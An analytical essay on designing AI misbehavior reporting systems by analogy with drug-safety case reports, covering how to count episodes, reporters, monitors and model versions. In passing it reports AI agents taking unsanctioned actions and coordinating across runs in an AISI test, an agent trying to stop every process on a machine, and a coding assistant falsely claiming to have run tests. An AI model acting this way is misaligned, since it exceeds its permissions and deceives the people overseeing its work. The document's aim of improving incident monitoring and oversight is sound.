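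Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used evidence of roughly this quality in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched the social network X for posts in which people had shared a troubling exchange with an AI system, as a screenshot or a link to the conversation on the company's site. They treat the links as reliable because users cannot doctor a conversation that the company hosts, though anyone can fake a screenshot. Such a link is stronger evidence that an episode occurred than initials are that a patient exists.

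A patient can fall ill only so many times, but one user can produce almost unlimited episodes. A user could open 500 conversations in an afternoon and get the same bad answer in each. Those 500 episodes would be much weaker evidence of a widespread problem than 500 from different users, so a count of episodes needs a count of distinct users beside it.

It can also be hard to say where an episode begins and ends, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems. A single action is often too small a unit. OpenAI found that each step of a long-running model's work can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve, and it changed its monitoring to review whole runs. But one run may also be too small. In AISI's test, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.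 Drug-safety reports link related cases, such as those of a mother and her baby, and AI reports might do the same, with reports on two connected runs each containing the other's number.

Some harms have no natural episode. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the decision process, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one event or as thousands, one for each family. Counting episodes works better for chatbots and agents, which work in sessions, than for an algorithm that shapes an institution's decisions for years.

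### Cases and flaws

J.K.'s dizziness is one case. Safety assessors infer from many cases whether Tarvolin tends to make people dizzy. That tendency would be a property of the drug, and no ICSR reports it directly. In AI, the corresponding property is a flaw, and people do report flaws directly.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a process for reporting flaws in AI models, adapted from the way security researchers report software vulnerabilities. It defines a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's "defined intent and scope". Intent is the model's stated purpose and expected performance. Scope is the range of uses the developer considers valid, with the known limitations. Both would appear in the model card, a document that developers publish with a model. The same behavior can therefore be a flaw in one model and not in another. For example,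 if a malware detector's card states that a certain way of disguising malware defeats the detector and that no fix is planned, a report of that disguise would not count as a flaw report.

This definition refers to behavior, so it leaves open whether one bad output is a flaw. Cattell and colleagues separate one-off errors, which fall within the model's expected error rate, from systematic ones. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, because everyone expects occasional misses, but a report that describes an easy way past the filter is valuable. They add that some outputs are unacceptable even once, and which ones has to be decided for each model. Their process accepts a submission with a single sample.

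*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common reporting form for AI flaws, separates the terms more clearly. It defines a flaw as "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. It is simplest to go one step further and use "flaw" for the standing condition and "case" for one occurrence. The question about a case is whether it happened, but a flaw may still be there afterward, so the developer has to find out whether it can produce another case.

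In drug safety, the cases normally come first. In AI, a researcher can find a flaw by testing before it has affected any ordinary user, and a system that accepted only cases from live use could not record the flaw until such a case occurred. The AI Incident Database had a similar problem. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports the database had received about Israeli forces' use of facial recognition at checkpoints for Palestinians. None counted as an incident because none contained a known misidentification. The paper proposes a second category, the "issue", for alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The idea comes from computer security, which records a weakness in software separately from any break-in that exploits it.

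The two kinds of report can overlap. A researcher who gets a model to misbehave in a test has found evidence of a flaw, but the test run was also an episode with a date and a log. She could report it as a case, provided the record identifies it as a test.

### How many cases

Once the episode is the unit, most of the puzzles about counting have an answer, though it is not always a convenient one.

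| What happened | Episodes | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives the same wrong dose of a painkiller in 10,000 separate conversations | 10,000 | One full report, with short linked entries or a total for the rest |
| An agent publishes one false statement and 10,000 people read it | 1 | One case, with the number of people affected |
| Ten people report the same transcript | 1 | One case with ten reporters |
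| An agent commits three misdeeds in one run | 1 | One case with three events |

Under the drug rule, a chatbot that gave 10,000 patients the wrong dose would generate 10,000 cases, but nobody would gain from 10,000 nearly identical narratives. Paeth and colleagues note that when an application has millions of users, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people. McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant" for incidents that have the same causes, similar harms and the same system as one already in the database. If the first wrong dose were incident 950 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), variant 37 could be numbered AIID:950.37. Editors investigate the first incident in full and spend much less time on its variants.

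That scheme assumes that someone can tell whether two episodes have the same cause. This is a fairly safe assumption when one model gives identical answers, but if two agents delete files at different companies, finding out may take an investigation. Until then, the cautious course is to keep the cases separate and link them.

Ten reports of one transcript should be easy to merge if they all contain the session identifier. Without it, the work resembles duplicate detection in drug databases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues began with 895 posts that contained credible evidence of scheming (which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) or related behavior. They first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the texts were similar enough, and checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. This left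 698 incidents, about a fifth fewer than the number of posts. They acknowledge that the method could miss some duplicates and merge some distinct incidents.

Duplication can be much heavier in collections of news stories. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,300 reports for 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database in October 2025, where editors had already grouped the reports by incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. The search found 77 matching entries for 2025, and removing duplicates and general stories about the problem left three individual cases.

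AISI's test shows how much the choice of unit can change a total. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions but declared one security incident. It says the 19 "were not separate incidents" because they clustered into a few connected behaviors. Under the scheme above, AISI would report 10 linked cases containing 19 events, and the incident would be the investigation that links the cases.

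Counting runs also lets readers compare models. Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the other nine runs must also be from that model. That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The 17 actions can't be turned into a similar percentage, because a run can contain any number of actions. The percentages still call for caution, because the runs were not independent (some agents used what others had left behind) and AISI had switched off safety filters that the public versions have.

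### Rates are not cases

Developers publish much of what they know about misbehavior as rates. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results, might state that the model misreported its own work in under 1% of runs. Such a rate can be more informative than any single case, but it is not a case, for the same reason that "Twenty patients experienced" is not one. Readers cannot pick out a particular run, check it or tell whether another report refers to it.

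E2D(R1) counts the animal study that suggests a drug causes cancer among the "important safety findings" that companies send to regulators outside the case-report route. Laboratory, epidemiological and clinical studies can produce them too. When a company studies existing medical records, E2D(R1) says it should not turn the harmful events it finds there into ICSRs unless regional rules require it. A regulator may ask for a summary in the final study report instead. A rate from a system card is much more like these findings than like J.K.'s email. A rate alarming enough to change the judgement of whether a model is safe to use should reach the authority quickly, but not as an entry in a database of cases.

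The resemblance is imperfect because an epidemiologist working from anonymous records may be unable to reach the patients counted in a rate, whereas a developer usually has the log of every test run. The developer could therefore send the rate by the separate route and attach a few of the worst runs as identified cases.

Public databases have mixed the two. The OECD's monitor filed the nearly 700 cases in the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues as one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues had the opposite problem with the AI Incident Database when they used a language model to estimate the number of harms behind each entry on chatbots and self-harm. They estimated two harms from two entries for 2024, and between 10,014 and 110,025 harms from 12 entries for 2025. Six of the 12 entries were about individual people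 and three were safety tests. Nearly all of the increase came from two general entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that case reports cannot measure the total amount of a harm this common and private, and that surveys and company data are needed for that. They made a rough estimate by extending OpenAI's published figures to all chatbots in the United States. Conversations in which the system responded badly rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The number of bad responses therefore rose by two thirds, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. Case reports would probably have shown only the rise. They are better suited to showing that something can happen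 and how it came about.

### Trivial reports and severity

The main objection to dropping the requirement for a victim is that it removes a useful barrier to trivial reports. Few people write to a drug company unless something unpleasant has happened to someone. If any departure from what a user intended can be a valid AI report, the system could fill up with reports of chatbots that miscounted the letters in a word or wrote a limerick instead of a sonnet, and the report about malicious code would be hard to find.

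But drug safety screens out trivial reports by their seriousness, not by the patient criterion. J.K.'s dizziness makes a valid report, but it stays out of the 15-day queue because it is not serious. AI reports could pass through a similar severity filter. Monitoring systems already sort on a large scale. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.4 million posts, which an inexpensive language model cut to 183,420. A stronger model then scored each of these out of nine for how convincing and how serious it was, and only 895 reached five. These were merged into 698 incidents, of which 516 scored exactly five, one scored eight and none scored nine. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a monitor inside OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and none reached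 the highest level.

Based on these figures, volume alone seems manageable, although neither system was handling reports that people had filed on a form. Filtering also takes work. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts burden the people who check them, and a small regulator could not count on having OpenAI's resources. The definition of misbehavior would also need to exclude ordinary errors, perhaps by drawing the line at the expected error rate, as Cattell and colleagues do.

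Another problem with borrowing the drug filter is that it mostly measures consequences. It would nearly always rank misbehavior without a victim as non-serious, which would bring back the requirement that premise 2 was meant to remove. An AI scale would have to give weight to what the model attempted and what stopped it. People will disagree about these judgements. For example, OpenAI classed the command that timed out as low severity, but someone who kept important work on that machine might have rated it higher.

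## The identifiable reporter: people, automated monitors and developers

Someone or something has to bring an episode to the attention of a developer or an authority. In drug safety, this is always a person, called the reporter or primary source, who supplies facts about the case. A company needs only one detail to show that this person exists. Under EMA's text of E2D(R1), this detail can be a name, initials, an email address, a telephone number, a country, or a qualification such as lawyer or consumer.

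The reporter criterion, like the patient criterion, is meant to help establish that a report is authentic, allow follow-up and control duplicates. One detail rarely serves all three purposes. The word "pharmacist" is some evidence that a real person made the report, but it gives no way to contact that person. Because software now detects many AI episodes, each purpose is worth considering separately.

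The reporter must also have experienced the event or have first-hand information about it. A daughter who saw her father faint qualifies, but a neighbour who heard the story from her does not. E2D(R1) treats the neighbour's account as incomplete, but the company should still try to verify that the patient and reporter are real, where this is legal and practical.

A reporter who wants to stay anonymous counts as identifiable as long as the company knows the person exists. A woman who telephones and refuses to give her name qualifies because an employee has spoken to her. As with patients, a social media handle alone is not enough. The company can write to the account and ask for one identifying detail, although E2D(R1) advises caution about following up on messages marked as private.

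### Primary sources and senders

The primary source supplies the facts, and the sender gathers and transmits them. In the Tarvolin liver case, the pharmacist was the primary source and Norvane was the sender. If the liver specialist had also given Norvane information, the case would have had two primary sources. In each record, the sender marks exactly one primary source as the "primary source for regulatory purposes", normally the person who first supplied facts. EMA's edition of the E2B guide warns senders not to use this field to rank the sources.

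One person can fill several roles. J.K. was both patient and reporter, and the guide's list of sender types includes patients and health professionals. The record still has separate blocks for the source and the sender, which makes it harder for a sender's summary to replace what the witness said. Under E2D(R1), a company keeps the reporter's own description, passes it on unfiltered and labels its own evaluations as such.

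The same separation would work for many AI reports. Suppose a travel agency's booking assistant, which runs on another company's model, books a customer on a flight she had declined. She complains to the agency, the agency tells the developer, and the developer tells a regulator. The customer is the primary source, and the two companies are senders. If the agency's technician then reads the log and finds that the assistant ignored an error message, he becomes a second primary source because he has first-hand information the customer lacked.

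News stories fit the identifiable-reporter criterion less well. A journalist who writes about a chatbot's bad advice usually heard about it from a user, and an editor who enters the story in a public database is one step further removed. E2D(R1) allows companies to collect cases from the press, but those cases must meet the same minimum criteria as any other. An AI database that applied this rule would have to trace many of its entries back to someone who saw the conversation.

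### A screenshot from an unknown account

Suppose an account called @quietharbor posts a screenshot in which a chatbot tells a user to stop taking insulin. The account has no name or location and does not reply to messages. Under the drug rule, there is no identifiable reporter. The poster may not have witnessed the exchange either, since people often repost screenshots.

If the post also includes a link to the conversation on the developer's site, the link can establish authenticity without the poster's name. It also helps identify duplicates, because 50 accounts that share the same link are describing one episode. It doesn't help with follow-up, because nobody can ask whether the user acted on the advice or what happened next.

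A sensible rule would accept the report if a link or session identifier leads to a record that someone can check. A screenshot alone would remain an incomplete case until the poster supplied more information or the developer found the conversation in its logs. This is more lenient than the drug rule, but the difference is reasonable because drug companies have no comparable log of what happened to each patient.

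### An automated monitor with no human witness

Cases flagged by automated monitors are now common. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated checks that developers use. Fast classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower classifiers re-examine what the fast ones flag, and other programs periodically search stored logs for problems the classifiers missed.

Monitors still miss many incidents, and people find some of them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. The study identified AI incidents by the service involved or by words such as "GPT" in the title, excluded any still active, and compared the rest with an equal number from other cloud services. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3%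 of the AI incidents but only 13.7% of the others, and monitors detected the rest.

| | AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among human reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitor reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

Monitors were therefore slightly more reliable than people in ordinary cloud services but less reliable in AI services. Chen and colleagues point out that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors had been adapted from tools for other kinds of service. In AI services, about 9% of monitors' reports had to move to a different team, compared with 14.3% of people's reports.

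Most of these incidents were service failures rather than misbehavior by a model. When Chen and colleagues studied a set of high-severity AI incidents more closely, they classed 49.8% as degraded performance, 35.7% as deployment failures and 14.5% as invalid output. The 38.3% therefore doesn't measure how much misbehavior people find. The human share could well be higher for misbehavior, because users often reported the invalid outputs, but the study gives no separate figure. The study also covers a single company, and its data ended almost three years ago, so monitoring may have improved since.

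Suppose a monitor flags an unattended run in which an agent copied a password into a public file. The log can show that the run took place, and the run's identifier can show whether two monitors flagged the same run. But the log and the monitor may not be enough to answer a follow-up question, such as whether the agent's user had approved the copying.

The simplest solution is to require a named person who either saw the episode or has read its log. If a hospital heart monitor recorded an abnormal rhythm while no staff were in the room, the nurse who read the trace in the morning would presumably be the reporter, and the trace would be evidence. This criterion extends the drug rule to AI by analogy and is not part of any adopted standard.

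The reviewer should also keep the monitor's label, such as "credential theft", separate from the transcript. The label is an interpretation, much like the medical code that a drug company assigns to a patient's own words.

A monitor that reads every session is like a nurse who calls every patient in a support programme. Its alerts are closer to solicited reports than to spontaneous ones, so they should not be given the presumption of suspicion that applies to spontaneous reports, particularly if one in nine alerts is a false alarm, as in the Microsoft data.

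Whether a developer has too many alerts for people to read depends on the alert threshold. OpenAI's internal monitor averaged about seven moderate-severity alerts a day, which a small team could review. A developer with far more alerts could report the unread ones as a total and submit only the reviewed ones as cases.

### A model that reports on itself or another model

An agent may finish a task with a message that it deleted the wrong folder, or a second agent that checks its work may report the deletion. Either message could be valuable because it may point to conduct that no monitor was looking for and that the person who assigned the task might otherwise not notice for weeks.

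A model is not a person, so it cannot meet the drug-safety criterion for a reporter as written. There are also practical reasons not to change the criterion to admit models. A model can produce a fluent account of a deletion that never happened, just as the coding assistant in the earlier example claimed to have run tests it never ran. A second model's agreement adds less than a second human witness would if the two models share weaknesses. The report's authenticity therefore has to be established from the log or the missing folder.

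Follow-up with a model is also difficult, because a new session may have no memory of the run and its answers could be guesses. Even a session that is given the log has only the evidence that a human investigator could read. Duplicate reports are easier to handle, because those from five agents in one run should all contain the same run identifier.

The closest drug-safety parallel is probably the neighbour's second-hand account. The developer should keep the model's message and follow it up, but the case would remain incomplete until a person had checked the log. That person would be the reporter. The record would quote the message and name the model that produced it, so that nobody mistook it for the reporter's own finding.

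### A developer that is witness, sender and maker

A drug company often both sends the case and makes the suspect product. This conflict of interest is tolerable partly because the patient and the doctor are outside the company. If Norvane ignored the pharmacist's call, she could write to the French regulator herself.

When a model misbehaves inside the company that built it, there may be no outside reporter. The developer's own staff or software detects the episode, and the developer decides whether to report its own product. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

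The reporter criterion offers little protection when a developer reports on its own model, because the criterion's authenticity test is meant to catch invented reports. A developer has little reason to invent a case against its own model, but it may have reasons to omit or understate one. Follow-up should be easy, since the developer has the logs and the staff, but it depends on the developer's willingness to answer. Duplicates are easy to detect if everyone uses the developer's run identifiers.

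Some safeguards could make submitted reports more trustworthy. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that unauthorised changes can be detected and recording who accesses them. A receiver could also ask for the names of the employee who read the transcript and the person who approved the report. E2B(R3) already has optional fields for the person responsible for sending a case (C.3.3). An outside reviewer with access to the original log would be an even stronger safeguard.

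None of this reveals a case that the developer never sends. An outside inspector might find it, or an employee might report it.

### Anonymity and follow-up

Under E2B(R3), a reporter can be anonymous to the regulator and still be reachable for follow-up. If Norvane knows the pharmacist's name but may not share it, it enters the code for masked information, and the regulator can send its questions through Norvane. If a report arrives as an unsigned letter with no return address, neither Norvane nor the regulator can contact the reporter.

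AI reporting forms often don't make this distinction. Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed allow anonymity, although their own form does not require reporters to identify themselves. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose requires a first name and surname but makes contact details optional. Requiring contact details and making the name optional would be more useful, because an investigator can send questions to a working address without knowing the reporter's name, but may be unable to reach a reporter from a name alone.

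AI reports can probably allow more anonymity than drug reports, since a log can provide much of the evidence that would otherwise come from a witness. This doesn't hold when employees report their employer, because the accused company controls the log. These employees also risk the most by reporting. By early October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The researchers also say the dismissals will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Whichever account is right, colleagues now have reason to wonder which disclosures could get them fired.

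California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gives some of these employees a protected way to report. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, a large developer must have a reasonable internal process for anonymous disclosures and must send each person who makes one a monthly update. Those updates require a way to contact the anonymous person, which investigators could also use to ask questions. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the company must share disclosures with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those the employee has accused. Developers also may not prevent covered employees from reporting such matters to outside authorities.

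The law would not cover every useful misbehavior report. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The anonymous process is for employees who believe in good faith that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw an agent try to stop every process on one machine might have trouble meeting that test.

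California's general whistleblower law covers employees in all industries. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects people who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law to a government agency, law enforcement or someone with authority over them. But a model can misbehave without anyone breaking the law, and a database run by a non-profit group is not one of those recipients.

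Even a well-designed anonymous channel can expose an employee through the details of the case. If only four people had access to a test run, its identifier and date narrow the search to those four. But these details also establish that the episode took place, so removing them would weaken the report. The employee could instead give them to a regulator, which would mask them in any copy it shared. When the regulator asked the developer for evidence, it could request a whole week's logs to avoid revealing which run was reported.

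## The suspect product: naming the model version and how it was deployed

The pharmacist in Lyon met the product criterion with one word, "Tarvolin". The minimum in EMA's edition of the E2B guide does not include a strength, manufacturer or batch. An AI report can likewise begin with "ChatGPT", but that name identifies the product much less precisely. Two people who use the same chatbot on the same afternoon may get answers from different models with different instructions and tools.

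### How the drug record names a product

E2B(R3) has fields for several levels of precision. The table fills them in for Tarvolin, with an invented substance and batch number.

| Level | Field | Entry for Tarvolin |
|---|---|---|
| Name as the reporter gave it | G.k.2.2 | "Tarvolin" |
| Medicinal product identifier (MPID) | G.k.2.1.1b | A code for Norvane's 10 mg tablet as sold in France |
| Pharmaceutical product identifier (PhPID) | G.k.2.1.2b | A code for any company's 10 mg tablet of the same substance |
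| Substance and strength | G.k.2.3.r | Tarvolate, 10 mg |
| Authorisation holder | G.k.3.3 | Norvane |
| Dose | G.k.4.r.1 to G.k.4.r.3 | 10 mg every 1 day |
| Batch number | G.k.4.r.7 | TV5312 |
| Route | G.k.4.r.10 | By mouth |
| Indication | G.k.7.r.1 | High blood pressure |

E2B(R3) always requires only one of these fields, the reporter's own name for the drug. The sender keeps that name even after finding an exact code. The code can be very important because brand names vary between countries. According to *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product*, one company's version of the drug teriparatide uses 11 European approval procedures, each with a different brand name.

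A sender who has the MPID leaves the PhPID, substance and strength blank, since the MPID already determines them. A sender with neither identifier gives the substance by name. If a trial drug has no brand name yet, the sender can give whatever they know under the guide, even if that is only a code.

The dose, batch, route and indication describe how the patient used the drug. A report can include more than one dosage entry, so it can list two batch numbers for a patient who finished one box of Tarvolin and opened another. The batch field is optional for every drug, although the guide calls it particularly important for vaccines and biologics.

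### Batch numbers in reports on biologics

Biologics are medicines that come from living cells or organisms, and two batches of the same product can differ slightly. Companies also change how they make a product over the years. A batch number lets an investigator trace a case to one production run and the process used to make it. This makes it the closest thing in drug safety to a model snapshot, a fixed version of an AI model. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers release new snapshots to change something, while drug companies try to make every batch the same.

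Even a small number of similar products can be hard to tell apart in case reports. Between 1998 and 2004, cases of pure red cell aplasia, a disorder in which the body stops making red blood cells, rose in Europe. *Biosimilars 101* recounts that investigators eventually linked the rise to a manufacturing change in Eprex, a drug that stimulates red blood cell production. Only three drugs of that type were on the market, but identifying the one responsible was slow and difficult.

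Vermeer, Giezen and colleagues (2019), in *Identifiability of Biologicals in Adverse Drug Reaction Reports*, measured how often European reports are precise enough for this kind of investigation. They examined 49,003 reports on ten kinds of biologic from EudraVigilance, the EU's database, from January 2011 to June 2016. Of the 52,591 suspect biologics in those reports, 96.7% had an identifiable product but only 20.5% had a batch number. The share with a batch number ranged from 1.8% for follitropin alfa, a fertility drug, to 69.3% for human immunoglobulins. The overall share showed no clear trend over time, falling from 29.3% in 2011 to 11.4% in 2012 and reaching 23.5% in the first half of 2016.

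British figures are lower. *The UK BIO-TRAC Study* (Klein, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) examined 6,108 electronic reports on biologics that patients and health professionals sent to the UK regulator between 2009 and 2017. Only 38% of the suspect biologics had an identifiable brand name, and 15% had a batch number. The study used the drug name exactly as the reporter typed it and excluded reports that came through companies.

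Leaving out the company reports probably explains little of the gap between 38% and 96.7%. *Identifiability of Biologicals* (Correia Pinheiro, Giezen and colleagues, 2021) found that reports in EudraVigilance named the product about equally often whether a regulator (90.5%) or a company (92.9%) had received them first. The use of typed names may matter more, since someone could fill in the brand before a report reaches the European database.

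Correia Pinheiro and colleagues also found that the share of biologics with an identifiable product name fell from 94.8% in 2011 to 87.9% in 2019, mainly because of five drugs used mostly in cancer care. For one of them, rituximab, the share was only 63% in 2019. They suggest this is because a hospital pharmacy prepares the infusion and a nurse gives it, so the person who reports a reaction may never have seen the package. Patients who inject themselves at home do see the package. In the British data, patients gave the brand name in 76% of their reports, compared with 25% for hospital doctors.

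Batch numbers are missing more often when the reaction is delayed. In the reports that Klein and colleagues could date, 54% had a batch number if the reaction began within a day of the dose, but under 3% did if it began more than a year later. A legal duty did not help much. After Britain put EU rules on identifying biologics into national law in 2012, the share of reports with a batch number rose from 11% that year to 17% the next, but brand names did not become more common.

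Vermeer and colleagues mention three causes of missing batch numbers. Pharmacies and hospitals often do not record them, reporters cannot always access existing records, and some reporters do not know they should include the batch number. A form with a box for the batch number addresses only the last cause.

### The fields an AI report would need

The person who sees an AI model misbehave often lacks the product details, like the hospital doctor who never saw the package. Suppose the travel agency assistant that booked an unwanted flight is called Trip Helper and runs on Petrel 3, a model from an imaginary developer named Halden. The table lists the fields a full record of the case might have. It extends the drug record by analogy and is not part of any adopted standard.

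| Field | Entry | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Halden | Agency and Halden |
| Product | Trip Helper | Customer and agency |
| Model family | Petrel 3 | Agency and Halden |
| Snapshot | petrel-3-2026-10-05 | Halden, and the agency if it chose a fixed snapshot |
| Mode | Low reasoning effort | Agency and Halden |
| Access channel | Chat window on the agency's website, connected to Halden's programming interface (API) | Customer for the website, agency for the rest |
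| System prompt | Version 14 | Agency |
| Tools and permissions | Flight search; payment with a stored card, no approval needed | Agency |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 | Agency |
| Surrounding software | The agency's booking program, version 2.8 | Agency |
| Fine-tuning | None | Agency, and Halden if it did the training |
| Setting of the run | Live use | Customer and agency |

The system prompt contains the standing instructions the model receives before the customer's first message. Sampling settings such as temperature control how much chance affects the model's choice of each word. The surrounding software, often called a harness, passes messages and tool results to and from the model. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a customer's own examples.

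The customer can fill in the product, the website and the fact that she was a real customer. The agency is the deployer in this case, and it knows most of the rest because it built the assistant. When someone uses a developer's own chatbot, the developer is also the deployer and should know nearly everything in the table. When someone downloads an open model and runs it at home, the developer may know nothing about the run, and only the user can say which file they ran.

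Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the location, which determines the relevant local law. Most existing forms collect only the model's name, which can leave the version and access channel unclear. The name "Claude", for example, covers several of Anthropic's model families, each with several versions, some with an optional "extended thinking" mode. People reach them through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor.

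One name can also cover both a model and its harness. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare versions of its models, each of which combines a model with a harness for clinical questions, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. When these versions search the web, they use a special index of medical sources. If one gave a wrong dose, the fault could be in the model, the harness or the index.

The deployment fields help distinguish these explanations. If ten agencies with different system prompts all report unapproved bookings from the same snapshot of Petrel 3, the model is the most likely cause. If Trip Helper keeps making such bookings through three successive snapshots while other agencies' assistants do not, the agency's prompt or software is the more likely cause. If the agency let the assistant pay without approval, it made a costly mistake possible whichever model it used.

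Identifying the snapshot matters most just after a change. Suppose Petrel's old snapshot makes an unapproved booking in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and a new one does so in 1 of every 1,000. In the week of the switch, the old snapshot handles 900,000 sessions and the new one 100,000. If people report every case, Halden receives about 90 reports from the old snapshot and 100 from the new. If they give the model only as "Petrel 3", the rate appears to have risen from 1 to 1.9 per 10,000, which Halden might mistake for chance variation. When they also identify the snapshot, Halden can see that the new one makes unapproved bookings ten times as often as the old one.

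Several models or tools may share suspicion, as Tarvolin and Belcillin did, and each would then need its own set of these fields.

### How model names fail

A reporter who copies a model's name exactly may still not have identified the model, because many names are aliases that the developer can redirect to a new snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* has an entry for 24 June 2026 on one such alias, "chat-latest", which then pointed to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT. OpenAI redirected it again on 7 October and on 24 November, when it added that it would keep updating the snapshot regularly. Someone who used chat-latest on 6 October and 8 October could have used two different models under the same name.

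The forum post *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes OpenAI's 2023 explanation that a new model improves on most of the company's metrics but may perform worse on some tasks. For that reason, OpenAI lets API customers stay on a fixed version.

The rules for names also change. In 2025, Anthropic usually moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release, according to its *Models overview*. Since the 4.6 generation, it has given each snapshot a permanent name without a date, and any update gets a new name. So "claude-sonnet-4-6" is one fixed snapshot, but "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic describes confusion about this as common, and a regulator's clerk can't reasonably be expected to know the difference.

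Companies between the developer and the user can add their own aliases. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, offers a "latest" alias for Claude Opus and redirects it automatically whenever Anthropic releases a new version. A customer who uses this alias gets a changing model even if Anthropic's own names are permanent. The user of a finished product may have no way to tell which version it uses. In early 2026, a customer of the software-building platform Replit asked on its forum whether its GPT-4o feature used a fixed snapshot or an alias that might soon stop working (*Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*).

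One snapshot can also have several names. Anthropic's 2025 list gives three identifiers for the same snapshot of Claude Haiku 3, depending on the platform. Three reports about it could seem to be about three models unless someone converts the names to a common code, like the MPID for drugs.

Routers cause a different problem because they choose a model for each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send some questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. Users saw one product but might get answers from both models in one conversation.

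The drug record can already handle similar uncertainty. In a blinded trial, patients and doctors do not know who is getting which treatment. If a sender must report a case before unblinding, it marks the product as blinded and lists each possible suspect separately. A report about a routed conversation could likewise list every model the router might have used until the developer checks the log. E2B(R3) also covers cases where a pharmacist hands out the wrong drug. The sender lists the dispensed drug as the suspect and the prescribed one as "not administered". The same two entries would work when a user selects one model and gets an answer from another.

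A deployment can also change without notice while the model stays the same. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. A report that gave the exact model snapshot but neither the system prompt nor the time would have led investigators to look for the fault in the model.

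Finally, names go out of use. In a notice dated 8 May 2026 on its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI set a 10 August shutdown for "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", which had kept "latest" in their names after newer models replaced them. If a customer reported in September that one of them had misbehaved in July, the name would be accurate, but the customer could no longer use it to run the model again.

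### Letting the developer find the version

Because names are unreliable, an AI report should probably be valid if it gives whatever name the reporter knows. The deployer and the developer can then work out the version from a session identifier and the time of the episode.

Suppose a customer reports that on 12 October, at about 3 pm, Trip Helper booked a flight she had declined, and she includes the booking reference. The agency finds the session in its log, where the assistant had requested a model called "petrel-latest". The agency adds this name to the record, along with the system prompt, settings and tools. Halden then looks up the request and finds that petrel-latest pointed to petrel-3-2026-10-05 at that moment. The record should keep all three names (Trip Helper, petrel-latest and petrel-3-2026-10-05) and show who supplied each, so that a later reader can correct a mistake in the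 lookup.

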